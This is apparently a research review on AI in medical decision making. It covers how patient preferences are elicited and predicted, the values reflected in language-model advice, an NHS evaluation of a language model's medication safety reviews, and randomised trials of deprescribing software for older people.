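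In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch object instead that they expect many AI systems to be black boxes, meaning that nobody can explain why a given input leads to a given output. They assume that AI systems will eventually be more accurate than doctors, which would normally oblige doctors to follow them. In their example, a neural network ranks removing both breasts as the treatment most likely to succeed against a woman's cancer, and gives a low probability to the hormone treatment she would prefer. Her doctor can tell her the side effects of each but not why the hormone treatment scored so badly, and they argue that she cannot make an informed choice without knowing this. They don't see values as the obstacle, because the doctor and patient can discuss those between themselves and choose another treatment if the recommended one conflicts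 with them.

Doctors already prescribe some drugs that work for unknown reasons. Bjerring and Busch reply that a doctor can say who took part in such a drug's trials and how researchers measured its effect, but may have no comparable information about a network that combines hundreds of variables. This contrast seems overstated, because researchers can also run a trial of a black-box system, and the doctor could then describe who took part and how they fared. An explanation of the system's recommendation would still be useful to the woman in the example. If the hormone treatment scored badly because many women stopped taking it, and she was confident that she would keep taking it, the low score would not apply to her.

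### Asking patients for their weights

The natural reply to both objections is to ask patients what they want and enter their answers into the calculation. The anticoagulant rule does this, and it would satisfy McDougall because the patient's weights determine the result. It would only partly answer Bjerring and Busch, since the risk estimates might still come from a black box. Little evidence exists on how well the approach works in practice. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and colleagues (2026), in *AI and shared decision-making*, reviewed the research on how AI affects shared decisions and found 30 conceptual papers but only six experimental studies. They list failure to consider patients' preferences among the main risks.

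Researchers have built simple tools for asking patients what matters most to them. One by Fried and colleagues has the patient rank four outcomes: staying alive, staying independent, reducing pain and reducing other symptoms. When they tried it with 357 older people in 2011, about three-quarters put independence first and about one in ten put staying alive first. A ranking can rule out some objectives, such as survival alone, but it doesn't show how much weight to give each outcome. Someone who puts independence first might give up a month of life for it, or five years. The ranking also doesn't settle whether to take an anticoagulant, since a stroke and a serious bleed can each take away a person's independence.

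Few people have considered how many bleeds would be as bad as one stroke, so most have no weight ready to report. *Guided Goals of Care Conversations* analysed recordings of 27 telephone conversations between veterans with chronic heart or lung disease and a nurse or social worker, and described preferences that were still evolving. A form that the patient fills in before the appointment may therefore record a first guess, which the software would treat as settled.

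The calculation does not always need an exact weight. A clinician could work out where the recommendation reverses and ask the patient which side of that point they are on. For a patient like those in ELDERCARE-AF, it is enough to know that she does not consider a bleed three times as bad as a stroke. For the patient at lower risk, the answer depends on fine distinctions, and telling her that the choice is close would be more honest than calculating which option is better.

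Illness can also change what people want. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a systematic review in which most patients' wishes about end-of-life care were stable, but about 30% changed unpredictably. A person who once called life in a wheelchair unbearable may later find it tolerable, so a weight stored in the record needs a date and an occasional check.

Even a clear and current preference has no effect on treatment unless someone acts on it. The ASCO Post's *Treatment Modifications and Outcomes for Older Adults With Advanced Cancer* reports on a trial in which fewer than one in ten participants put longer survival ahead of quality of life. Participants' preferences had no detectable association with whether their doctors modified the treatment at the outset. Software could help by showing doctors the patient's preference when they prescribe.

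### Predicting what a patient would want

Some patients cannot say what they want, for example because of dementia or a severe stroke. A relative then usually tries to decide as the patient would have. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that relatives do no better than chance, which seems too harsh. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review that found they were wrong a third or more of the time, while chance would be wrong half the time on a yes-or-no question. Even a third is a high error rate for decisions of this kind.

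*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes a statistical alternative that Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014. Researchers would survey large numbers of people about their circumstances, values and treatment wishes, and then predict an incapacitated patient's wishes from those of similar people. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) tested a version of this on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland, predicting whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another added information likely to be in a medical record, and a third added more about the person's own preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners did, with accuracy of up to 70.6%.

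That is a real improvement on the partners, but it is still wrong for about three people in ten. The figure is also hard to judge without knowing how often one would be right by always guessing the more common answer. And it concerns a single yes-or-no question, which is much simpler than working out how much weight someone gives to strokes, bleeds and tablets.

A common complaint is that such a model treats the patient as a member of a group. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that a decision should reflect the patient's own values, which correlations with age, race or income do not. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) propose to meet this complaint by further training a language model on material by or about the individual patient, so that it could simulate that person's answers. They have not yet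 completed a prototype, and they accept that nobody can fully check a prediction about someone who can no longer say whether it is right. Researchers can compare predictions with the answers of people who can still decide, but those people are only imagining the situation.

When patients can still speak, a prediction is a poor substitute for asking them, but it could be a useful first draft. Earp and colleagues mention other researchers' suggestion that a model fill in a person's advance directive (written instructions for future care), which the person then corrects while still able to.

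### The values in a language model's advice

Doctors who use language models seldom enter any weights, yet the advice still favours some outcomes over others. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which ones in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* They wrote 50 cases, each requiring a choice between two medically reasonable options. In one, a psychiatrist must either hold a patient in hospital against their will or let them go home. The researchers labelled each option by whether it promoted or violated four values: respecting the patient's wishes, doing good, avoiding harm and treating people fairly. Twelve language models answered every case ten times, and 25 physicians answered once.

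To estimate the four weights, the researchers took the difference between the two options' labels for each value, then found the weights that best predicted how often a model or physician chose one option over the other. Most models had clear priorities, which varied between models but mostly fell within the range found among the physicians. The weights are rough, because other physicians who labelled the same cases agreed with one another only 59% of the time.

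The physicians were often divided. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70% of their votes. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and its answers were no more variable where the physicians disagreed. An individual physician might be just as consistent, but nobody asked the physicians to answer the same case ten times. The main concern is that if thousands of doctors consult the same model, the priorities reflected in its answers will reach all of their patients, whereas a patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can find another doctor.

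Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested whether models change their advice when they learn what the patient wants. The study gave four models a cancer case and a heart case, each with either no stated patient preference or one of twelve, such as valuing quality of life over length of life. Each model rated its own recommendation from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). With no preference stated, average ratings ranged from 2.0 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro to 3.5 for GPT-5.2, so the same patient would get noticeably different advice depending on which model the doctor used.

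Every answer acknowledged the stated preference, but the ratings moved by only about half a point to one point on average. When a preference had an obvious direction, the advice moved that way in 63% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. When Basu instructed GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before answering, the ratings moved slightly less. Having it score each treatment against several criteria seemed to help a little, but chance could explain the gain.

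Basu used only two cases, and no clinician checked the ratings. Advice that changes little can also be correct. In the anticoagulant example, a patient at high risk of stroke could raise the weight she gives to bleeding from 0.5 to 2, and the recommendation should stay the same. To distinguish a failure to respond to preferences from good judgement, researchers would need to test cases where they know the weight at which the recommendation should reverse, and see whether the advice changes there. Until someone has done that, a doctor should not take a sentence like "given your preference for fewer side effects" as evidence that the preference affected the advice.

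Language models may also weigh the interests of other patients. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that in dilemmas about rare diseases, models prioritized equal distribution of resources over benefit to the patient. A health service might want this, but a patient who asks which treatment is best would probably not expect it. The researchers have not yet compared the models' choices with those of ethicists and specialists, so it is unclear whether clinicians would choose differently.

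### Starting from the patient's goals

Patient Priorities Care, an American approach for older people with several chronic conditions, does not use numerical weights. Tinetti, Hashmi and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Patient Priorities–Aligned Care for Older Adults With Multiple Conditions*. A trained member of the care team helps the patient say what matters to them and turn it into specific, realistic goals, such as walking to the shops twice a week. The patient also says which medicines, tests and appointments seem helpful, which are a nuisance, and which health problem they most want to tackle. The clinician finds all this in the record and uses it to decide with the patient what to start, stop or continue. Often they try a change and see whether it brings the goal closer.

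*Association of Patient Priorities-Aligned Decision-Making With Patient Outcomes* (2019) compared 163 patients at a Connecticut practice that used this approach with 203 at one that did not. During follow-up of up to nine months, 52.0% of the first group had a medicine stopped, compared with 33.8% of the second, after adjustment for differences between the patients. Clinicians also ordered fewer diagnostic tests for the first group, whose treatment burden fell by five points more than the second group's on a scale of 0 to 150. The two groups gave similar answers on a questionnaire about shared decision-making.

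*Implementation of Patient Priorities Care Within a VA Geriatrics Clinic* (Freytag, Dindo and colleagues, 2019) compared the records of 36 veterans who received Patient Priorities Care with those of 36 similar veterans who received usual care. Clinicians added significantly fewer medicines for the Patient Priorities Care group and referred them to more community services, according to I.M. Matters' *Pinpoint patients' top priorities* (2021).

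In a 2024 study, Tinetti and colleagues tested the approach at the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio, away from where its developers worked. The study included 264 patients at two sites, who each had about six chronic conditions and eight regular medicines.

| Result at follow-up | Patient Priorities Care | Usual care | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment burden (0 to 150, lower is better) | 12.7 | 17.9 | 0.07 |
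| Said the clinician asked what they thought was best when prescribing | 72.5% | 52.1% | 0.07 |
| Gave the top score for shared decision-making | 58.5% | 61.9% | 0.69 |
| Days in a year spent in hospital or other care, or dead | 8.7 | 13.4 | 0.27 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. But the researchers had to halve their planned enrolment because of the pandemic, and the difference in treatment burden, 5.2 points, was almost the same as in Connecticut. Together, the two studies make a modest reduction in burden fairly likely. They provide little evidence on whether patients live longer or stay independent.

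Neither study was randomised, and each compared one practice with one other, so differences between the practices or their doctors could be mistaken for effects of the approach. *Dissemination of Patient Priorities Care* (Ritchey, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US veterans' health system began helping clinics adopt it in 2020 anyway. A randomised trial planned for 420 veterans should give a firmer answer. The VA Office of Research and Development's registry entry, *Effect of Patient Priorities Care Implementation in Older Veterans*, lists the trial as completed.

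Trying a change and watching the result works well when the patient can feel the difference. The woman with 12 medicines could stop naproxen for a few weeks and find out whether she can still get to the shops. She could not test an anticoagulant that way, because she would never know whether it had prevented a stroke. For preventive drugs, the clinician still has to estimate the risks and ask how she weighs them.

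## How well do AI systems review an older patient's medicines?

In a medication review, a clinician goes through everything a patient takes and decides what to continue, change, add or stop. The NHS lacks the capacity to carry out as many reviews as it aims to, so an AI system that could produce a good first draft would be useful.

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model on real patient records from Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England, rather than on invented cases or exam questions. An experienced clinician marked the results.

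### 277 patients

The researchers chose 300 patients from a test set of 200,000 adults, in three groups of 100. Records in the first group matched a known prescribing hazard, such as a beta blocker in someone with asthma. Patients in the second group had no such hazard but resembled the first group in age, sex, number of medicines and contact with their general practice. The third group came from the remaining hazard-free patients, half of whom the system had flagged. The researchers then removed 23 patients with poor data. The remaining 277 were a more complicated group than a typical practice would have.

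The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download. For each patient, it received a dated list of coded diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and hospital visits. It had to name any problems, give the evidence for each and propose a specific action. It could not look anything up or ask for more information.

| What the clinician checked | Correct |
|---|---|
| Did the system flag the patients who had a problem? | 206 of 206 |
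| Did it name all of their problems and no false ones? | 121 of those 206 |
| Did it also propose the right action? | 71 of those 121 |
| Did it leave alone the patients who had no problem? | 59 of 71 |

An output was fully correct if the system got both the problems and the action right, or if it rightly found nothing to do. The system did the first for 71 patients and the second for 59, so it was fully correct for 130 of 277 patients (46.9%). (The 71 successes in the third row and the 71 problem-free patients in the last row are different people.) Among patients with a problem, it was fully correct just over a third of the time, but it was rarely completely wrong. In 57 patients it listed both real and false problems, and in 28 it listed only real problems but missed at least one other.

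The perfect score in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because a program that flagged every patient would also score 100%. Three-quarters of the 277 patients had a problem and the system flagged 218 in total, so it had few chances to miss anyone.

The researchers used the third group to estimate how the system would perform among ordinary adults with no known hazard. It would flag about 46% of them, and about nine in ten flags would be correct. A practice with 10,000 such patients would therefore get about 4,600 flags, and someone would have to identify the roughly 450 false ones.

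### Five kinds of failure

The researchers found 178 separate failures in 148 patients and sorted them by cause.

| Failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting too confidently on uncertain information | 51 | Telling a patient to pause methotrexate, a drug for rheumatic disease, without consulting the specialist |
| Applying a guideline without adjusting it to the patient | 49 | Adding a blood pressure drug for a frail 82-year-old at risk of falls |
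| Misunderstanding how the health service works | 30 | Calling two strengths of ramipril a duplicate when the patient needs both to make up 3.75 mg |
| Stating something false | 25 | Claiming that Monomil XL, a heart drug, contains clopidogrel, which prevents clots |
| Choosing the right goal but an unsafe way to reach it | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once when the dose should come down over several weeks |

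One patient was an 80-year-old woman with coronary heart disease, heart failure and chronic kidney disease. Her frailty index was 0.33, a level few participants reached in the diabetes trials that Wightman and colleagues analysed. Nine months earlier she had stopped taking aspirin, a statin, an ACE inhibitor and a beta blocker. The system flagged all four as omissions and recommended restarting them. The clinician thought restarting them might be right for a younger, more robust patient, but that stopping had been appropriate end-of-life planning for this woman.

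The researchers had told the model to consider whether a patient was receiving end-of-life care, and that preventive medicines in very frail people did not call for action. The model recommended the drugs anyway. However, the coded record contained nothing about this patient's goals, so the clinician was also inferring that someone had stopped the drugs on purpose. The safest response would have been to find out why she had stopped taking them.

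The system also missed chances to recommend stopping medicines. An 87-year-old man with dementia and a history of falls was on the palliative care register, a list of patients thought to be near the end of life. The system flagged that he had two prescriptions for the same beta blocker, and that this drug could interact with his dementia medicine and contribute to his falls. It did not flag his aspirin or his statin, though he might not live long enough to benefit from the statin.

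The system also stopped medicines too readily, so its errors did not all favour more treatment. It told a patient with poorly controlled diabetes to stop metformin without suggesting a replacement. It told a woman to stop the contraceptive pill, which was less effective because of her weight, before discussing another method. In the case with the greatest potential for harm, it advised a 76-year-old with heart failure to stop verapamil immediately, without finding out that she took it to control her heart rate.

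A clinician rated the probable harm from following each faulty recommendation without checking it. About 48% would have done no harm, 44% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm, such as a need for further treatment. The advice about verapamil could have done severe harm, but none of the recommendations was likely to cause a death. In total, about 14 recommendations among 277 patients, or one for every 20 patients, could have done moderate or severe harm. The rate would probably be lower in ordinary practice, where fewer patients are this complicated, but it would be a serious concern if the system acted autonomously.

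### Complicated patients and repeated runs

The researchers combined the clinician's marks into a score between 0 and 1, with partial credit for partly correct answers. The average score was 0.83 for patients on up to four medicines and 0.65 for those on 15 or more, so the system was least reliable for the patients who most need a review. A cohort study cited in *Leveraging AI to Advance Age-Friendly Care in the Veterans Health Administration* also found that a language model could identify medicines to deprescribe but had limits in complex cases.

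Scores in the NHS study also fell with age and with the number of long-term conditions. Age, number of conditions and number of medicines rise together, so the researchers could not separate their effects. Together they explained only about 10% of the variation in scores, so a short list of medicines did not guarantee a good review.

The system often gave different reviews of the same record, which a doctor who ran it only once would not see. The researchers ran it ten times on each patient and had a language model score every run against the clinician's findings. Each patient's best and worst scores differed by an average of 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the system did not flag a patient on the first run, it had a 37% chance of flagging them on another run.

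The repeated runs also suggest that the main results are too favourable. The clinician read the system's output before judging each patient, which may have influenced the judgement. If it didn't, a fresh run should agree with the clinician about as often as the original did. The original run agreed with the clinician on whether there was a problem in 95.7% of patients, but the researchers calculate that a fresh run would agree in only 87.8%. They treat the difference of about eight percentage points as the minimum effect of seeing the output first.

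A second reviewer might also have disagreed with the clinician. The records of 73 patients matched a published prescribing hazard. The clinician thought the hazard needed no action in 22 of them, though nearly all 22 had some other problem.

The study's instructions may also have made the system look worse by contributing to some of its 51 overconfident answers. They required a specific action and ruled out answers such as referring the patient to a specialist without saying what should happen next.

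### What better data would fix

False statements about drugs are the easiest failures to fix, because software can look up the facts. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this approach at a Shanghai hospital. Software found the official leaflet for each drug and added its text to the model's instructions before the model reviewed the prescription. The share of prescriptions about which the model made a false statement fell from 19.7% to 4.7%. Most of the remaining errors involved drug interactions.

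Reference material does not always help. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested five models on invented hospital cases, with and without a searchable collection of reference material. Four models improved with the material, but the best one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 49% of prescribing errors with it and 51% without it. In any case, only 25 of the 178 failures in the NHS study were false statements.

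Fuller patient records would probably prevent more of these errors. For example, the system urgently recommended insulin for a 39-year-old with type 1 diabetes because her general practice had no insulin prescription on record. She must already have been getting it from a hospital, since people with type 1 diabetes cannot live without it. A combined general practice and hospital record would have shown this.

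Doctors' free-text notes can also explain why a patient takes a drug. In *RxReduce*, Michaels, Evans and colleagues (2026) built a deprescribing system for proton pump inhibitors, drugs such as omeprazole that reduce stomach acid and that patients often take for too long. The system searches a hospital patient's diagnoses and notes for a reason to continue the drug, then applies published rules to recommend continuing, reducing or stopping it. For most patients, the relevant facts were in the notes. The final version agreed with the project team's answer in 37 of 43 test cases, six of which were invented. One pharmacist checked those answers, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

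RxReduce considers only one class of drug, which avoids much of the difficulty. Its rules count long-term use of an anti-inflammatory painkiller by someone at risk of bleeding as a reason to continue a drug in that class. It would therefore probably recommend that the 79-year-old woman in Boyd and colleagues' example keep taking omeprazole because she takes naproxen, without assessing whether she still needs the naproxen.

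The system in the NHS study sometimes made errors even when it had the relevant information, so more data would not have prevented every failure. A 95-year-old man's record listed two ACE inhibitors, with a note that he would take one only until the other was back in stock, but the system still warned of a dangerous duplication. Its instructions explained that doctors often combine prescriptions to reach a particular dose, yet it repeatedly misinterpreted such combinations. It also missed that people should come off amitriptyline gradually, which required no extra facts about the patient. The clinician spotted these errors using the same records.

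### What better reasoning would fix

*Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on cases that supplied all the necessary facts. Its 467 questions were based on published safety rules, including the Beers Criteria, an American list of medicines that older people should usually avoid. Some questions presented a fixed case. Others came in pairs that differed in one fact that determined whether a rule applied, such as the patient's kidney function.

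The 28 models answered 63.6% of the fixed questions correctly on average, but only 45.1% of the questions with a changed fact. They answered both questions in a pair correctly only 20% of the time. Most models were worse at withdrawing a warning that no longer applied than at raising one that did. They often mentioned the changed fact in their explanations but kept the old warning in their answers. Basu found something similar with patients' preferences.

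Some of the drop may come from the test's format. When a warning no longer applies, the right answer is often "none of the above". Normand and colleagues cite a study in which models' scores on exam questions fell sharply when that was the correct option.

Hou and colleagues tested several models, including the one used in the NHS study, gpt-oss-120b. Their results give some idea of whether a stronger model would have avoided its mistakes. On questions with a changed fact, gpt-oss-120b scored 56.8%, slightly ahead of GPT-5.2 at 52.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at 69.9%, but it still answered both questions correctly in fewer than half of the pairs. A commercial model would therefore not necessarily have done better in the NHS study, although the best one probably would have. Developers have since released stronger models.

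Real hospital records are difficult for these models too. *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,547 moments at which a doctor had prescribed something new. The models had to choose from a list containing the doctor's actual prescriptions and five plausible but unsuitable ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro again did best, but it picked exactly the right set only 46.1% of the time. Even leading models overlooked facts in the record or failed to draw the right conclusion from them. The test treats the doctor's prescriptions as correct, which they may not always be, but a physician who checked 95 of the unsuitable options agreed that nearly all were clearly wrong for the patient.

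Longer reasoning does not seem to be enough to improve a model's reviews. In the NHS study, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.459 at its medium reasoning setting but 0.435 at its highest, mainly because the extra reasoning produced more false alarms. Specialised medical models did no better than general ones in Hou and colleagues' test, though many of the medical models were small.

Another option is to leave less of the reasoning to the language model and use ordinary software to check prescriptions against a list, which it does well. *Appropriateness over Numbers*, a 2026 review, describes a program that identified medicines on the Beers list in Chinese outpatients' prescriptions with 97.8% accuracy. The program could not detect problems that depended on missing test results or clinical details. According to the review, using decision support on a large scale has not by itself improved patients' health.

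ATLAS, the guideline network that Wang and colleagues built, goes further by applying fixed rules to the whole patient. They tested it on 201 invented cases based on STOPP/START, Beers and similar criteria. An answer counted as fully correct only if it recommended a suitable medicine and correctly identified the drugs to avoid, the cautions and the alternatives. ATLAS was fully correct in 92.0% of cases, compared with 38.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 34.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 32.3% for GPT-5.

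That comparison gave ATLAS an advantage, because it had the guidelines built in and the other models did not. Three clinicians then compared its answers with Gemini's in 40 cases without knowing which was which. They rated ATLAS 4.1 out of 5 for correctness and Gemini 3.8, a much smaller gap than in the earlier comparison, although a majority of them preferred ATLAS in 28 cases.

All the systems did badly when they had to ask for information. In another 76 cases, the researchers hid some crucial facts and allowed up to three questions. ATLAS was fully correct in 23.7% of these cases and the best general model in 7.9%. The cases also relied on Korean and Japanese guidelines, which may explain part of the drop from 92.0%. But older patients' records often leave out important information, so a system that cannot work out what to ask will have trouble with many real reviews.

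### Comparisons with pharmacists

It is hard to say how bad 46.9% is, because no second clinician reviewed the 277 NHS records unaided for comparison. *Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 language models with 27 hospital pharmacists on 100 questions about prescription errors. The pharmacists had two hours and could not look anything up.

On the 51 questions with one right answer, the pharmacists averaged between 83% and 90%, depending on seniority, and the best model scored 94%. On ten questions with several right answers, the best model got eight completely right, while the pharmacists averaged about two. On the remaining 39, the pharmacists and models had to identify what was wrong with a prescription and suggest a correction in their own words. The best model scored 0.43 out of 1, and the most senior pharmacists scored 0.32.

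The leading models know a lot about medicines, but pharmacists can look things up at work. The questions also came from textbooks, which supply the relevant facts and an agreed answer, so they could not test whether a model would mistake the planned withdrawal of a medicine for an accidental omission.

Two other studies tested pharmacists with and without help from AI. Liu and colleagues tested two junior pharmacists in Shanghai, and Ong and colleagues tested six pharmacists in Singapore, two of them senior.

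| | Shanghai | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 213 real outpatient prescriptions | 40 invented hospital cases with 91 errors |
| Typical number of medicines | 2 | 13 |
| Share of problems found by pharmacists alone | 55% | 46% |
| Share found by AI alone | 100% | 51% |
| Share found by pharmacists using AI | 98% | 61% |

In Shanghai, the AI alone caught every faulty prescription but also raised 15 false alarms. Pharmacists using the AI dismissed ten of the false alarms but also one genuine warning. They classified 97.2% of prescriptions correctly with the AI and 82.6% without it, while the AI alone classified 93.0% correctly. The pharmacists also took half as long when they used the AI.

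This was a much easier task than reviewing an older patient's medicines. In most of the faulty prescriptions, a drug did not match the recorded diagnosis. None contained a significant drug interaction. Neither the pharmacists nor the AI saw the patient's history or kidney function.

The Singapore cases more closely resembled the patients who most need a review, and the results were much less impressive. The differences between pharmacists, AI and the two together could be due to chance. The studies used different models and methods, so the number of medicines may not fully explain why their results differed. Performance in the Singapore cases did not clearly fall as the patients' medicines became more complex.

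The AI did not help the Singapore pharmacists with every type of error. They found 52% of dosing errors on their own but only 43% with the AI.

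## Does decision support for polypharmacy change prescribing and health?

A correct recommendation can help a patient only if a doctor acts on it and the patient agrees, and even then the change may not affect the patient's health. Over the past decade or so, researchers have tested this whole process, from recommendation to health outcome, in large randomised trials of software that reviews older people's medicines. The software used fixed rules, not language models. These trials are still the best evidence on what happens after a computer suggests changing an older person's medicines, because researchers followed thousands of patients, some for two years.

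### From a record to a list of recommendations

Many of these tools apply the STOPP/START criteria. To automate a STOPP rule, such as the one against anti-inflammatory painkillers in people with high blood pressure, programmers list the codes that doctors use for the drugs and for the condition. The software then looks for records with a code from each list, so it would flag naproxen for the 79-year-old woman with 12 medicines. Some rules also need a test result. For example, the software can't apply the rule against ACE inhibitors in patients with high potassium without a recent blood test.

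START rules, such as the one that flags patients with osteoporosis who take no bone-strengthening drug, are more error-prone because the treatment may be missing only from the record, as insulin was in the NHS evaluation.

The broadest STOPP rule applies to any drug taken without a good reason. Medical records often list diagnoses and drugs separately, so someone has to link them before the software can flag drugs with no matching diagnosis.

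### OPTICA

*Optimising prescribing in older adults with multimorbidity and polypharmacy in primary care* (Jungo, Ansorg and colleagues, 2023) reports OPTICA, a trial of such a tool in Swiss general practice. The 43 GPs recruited 323 patients aged 65 or over who had at least three long-term conditions and took at least five long-term medicines. The patients' median age was 77, and they took a median of seven long-term medicines. The researchers randomised the GPs rather than the patients, because a GP who had used the tool for one patient might start treating the others differently. The group with the tool had 21 GPs and 160 patients, and the comparison group had 22 GPs and 163 patients.

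The GPs with the tool, which is called STRIPA, carried out one review per patient in six steps:

1. The patient's medicines, conditions, test results and measurements went into STRIPA from the practice's records.
2. The GP checked and corrected them.
3. The GP dragged each medicine onto the condition it was for.
4. The GP ran the review, and STRIPA listed its recommendations.
5. The GP decided which of them to pursue.
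6. At the next appointment, the GP and patient decided together what to change.

Patients in the comparison group also discussed their medicines with their GP, in line with usual care, because the Swiss regulator required it. The trial therefore tested whether the software added anything to such a discussion.

The researchers measured two main outcomes after a year. The first was improvement on the Medication Appropriateness Index, on which an assessor gives each medicine 0 to 17 points for faults such as a wrong dose or a harmful interaction. A patient counted as improved if the total for all their medicines fell by at least one point. The second was whether the patient had fewer missing treatments than before.

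| Result after 12 months | With STRIPA | Usual discussion | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines became more appropriate | 43% | 41% | 1.05 (0.59 to 1.87) |
| Fewer missing treatments | 15% | 17% | 0.90 (0.41 to 1.96) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups, and here a ratio above 1 favours the software. Jungo and colleagues call both results inconclusive because the intervals are wide. For the first result, if 41% of patients improve without the software, the interval is compatible with 29% to 57% improving with it.

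However, the trial rules out effects as large as the researchers had planned for, though a modest benefit is still possible. They had expected the software to raise the share of patients whose medicines improved from 35% to 60%, and the share with fewer missing treatments from 10% to 30%. Those changes correspond to odds ratios of about 2.8 and 3.9, well above both intervals.

Falls, fractures and quality of life also did not clearly differ between the groups. At the end of the year, patients in the STRIPA group were on 7.8 medicines on average and the others were on 8.0.

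### From five recommendations to one change

STRIPA produced an average of 5.4 recommendations per patient. About 3.7 of these were to stop or start a medicine, and the rest concerned doses and interactions. GPs reported carrying out an average of 1.0 recommendation per patient. They followed 31 of 112 recommendations to stop a medicine (28%) and 11 of 77 to start one (14%). They carried out at least one recommendation of any kind for 58% of patients.

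These uptake figures are uncertain because they come from only seven of the 21 GPs and cover 53 patients. The GPs who sent in their results were probably the more enthusiastic ones, in which case uptake was lower among the rest.

When GPs rejected a recommendation, their most common reasons were that the patient was benefiting from their current medicines, that the advice did not suit the patient, and that earlier changes had gone badly. Nobody checked whether each rejection was justified, but some of the advice was easy to reject. The most frequent recommendation, 121 of 704, was to give a flu vaccine. Jungo and colleagues think this was probably because practices seldom recorded vaccines in the medication list, so many of these patients may already have been vaccinated. The third most frequent was aspirin for people with atrial fibrillation who cannot take an anticoagulant. European cardiology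 guidelines already advised against relying on aspirin alone to prevent strokes in atrial fibrillation, so ignoring this recommendation was consistent with newer evidence than the software used.

The researchers also point out that STRIPA did not consider patients' preferences, which may have made patients reluctant to accept its advice. Preferences entered the process only at the sixth step, after the software had made its list and the GP had shortened it.

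Most patients were willing in principle to stop medicines. At the start of OPTICA, all but 11% agreed that they would be willing to stop one or more medicines if their doctor said it was possible. According to *Deprescribing Education vs Usual Care for Patients With Cognitive Impairment*, more than 90% of older people are receptive to stopping unnecessary medicines. But it is easy to agree when no medicine has been named, and the same patient may feel differently when the doctor proposes stopping a specific one, such as a sleeping pill.

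### Seven trials

OPTICA was fairly small, and other trials have tested the same idea with more patients or more help for the doctor. *Optimizing Therapy to Prevent Avoidable Hospital Admissions in Multimorbid Older Adults (OPERAM)* (Blum, Sallevelt and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in which a research doctor and a pharmacist ran STRIPA for hospital patients. They then discussed its recommendations with the patient and the hospital doctor, and sent a report to the patient's GP. The process took an average of 97 minutes per patient. In SENATOR, another European hospital trial, the software sent the patient's doctors a single report without any discussion, and they were free to ignore it.

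In *Use of an electronic decision support tool to reduce polypharmacy*, Rieckert, Reeves and colleagues (2020) gave GPs in several European countries PRIMA-eDS, software that checks a patient's medicines for interactions, dosing problems, contraindications and missing reasons for prescribing, but does not suggest new medicines. In *Effectiveness of a complex intervention on Prioritising Multimedication in Multimorbidity (PRIMUM)*, Muth, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) also gave software to GPs, in Germany, but a healthcare assistant first interviewed each patient about their medicines and problems.

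The last two trials relied less on software. In SPPiRE, Irish GPs used a website with training videos and a template for the medication review, including a section on the patient's priorities (McCarthy, Clyne and colleagues, 2022, *GP-delivered medication review of polypharmacy, deprescribing, and patient priorities in older people*). In OPTIMIZE, which used no software, American patients with dementia or milder cognitive impairment received a brochure about stopping medicines, and their doctors received tip sheets (Green, Bayliss and colleagues, 2021, *Results of Optimize*).

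| Trial | Setting and size | Support for the doctor | Uptake of advice | Effect on prescribing | Effect on health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPTICA | 43 Swiss GPs, 323 patients | STRIPA, used once | 28% of "stop" and 14% of "start" advice | No clear effect | No clear effect on falls or quality of life |
| OPERAM | Hospitals in four countries, 2,008 patients | STRIPA, run by a doctor and a pharmacist | About 42% | No difference in overuse or underuse at two months | Drug-related admissions 21.9% against 22.4% |
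| SENATOR | Six European hospitals, 1,537 patients | One software report | About 15% | Not one of the trial's endpoints | Adverse drug reactions 24.5% against 24.8% |
| PRIMA-eDS | 359 practices in four countries, 3,904 patients | Software, used up to four times or more | No percentage in the main results | 0.45 fewer medicines | Admission or death: odds ratio 0.88 (0.73 to 1.07) |
| PRIMUM | 72 German practices, 505 patients | Assistant's interview and software | No percentage in the main results | No improvement | No clear effect on quality of life |
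| SPPiRE | 51 Irish practices, 404 patients | Website and review template | 78% of patients had the review | About 0.85 fewer medicines | No clear effect on quality of life |
| OPTIMIZE | 19 American clinics, 3,012 patients | Brochure and tip sheets | Not applicable | No difference in number of medicines | Not compared here |

The OPERAM uptake figure is the 1.16 changes made per patient divided by the 2.75 recommended. In PRIMA-eDS and SPPiRE, patients ended up on fewer medicines, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. No trial showed a clear effect on its main health outcome.

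PRIMA-eDS came closest to showing a health benefit. Over two years, 44.6% of patients whose GPs had the software had an unplanned hospital admission or died, compared with 48.4% of the others. When the researchers excluded patients who had withdrawn or missed the final visit, the difference grew and became statistically significant. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the patients who remained may differ between the groups in ways that randomisation no longer evens out. The original difference would mean one fewer admission or death for every 26 patients, which is a large effect to expect from stopping about half a medicine per patient.

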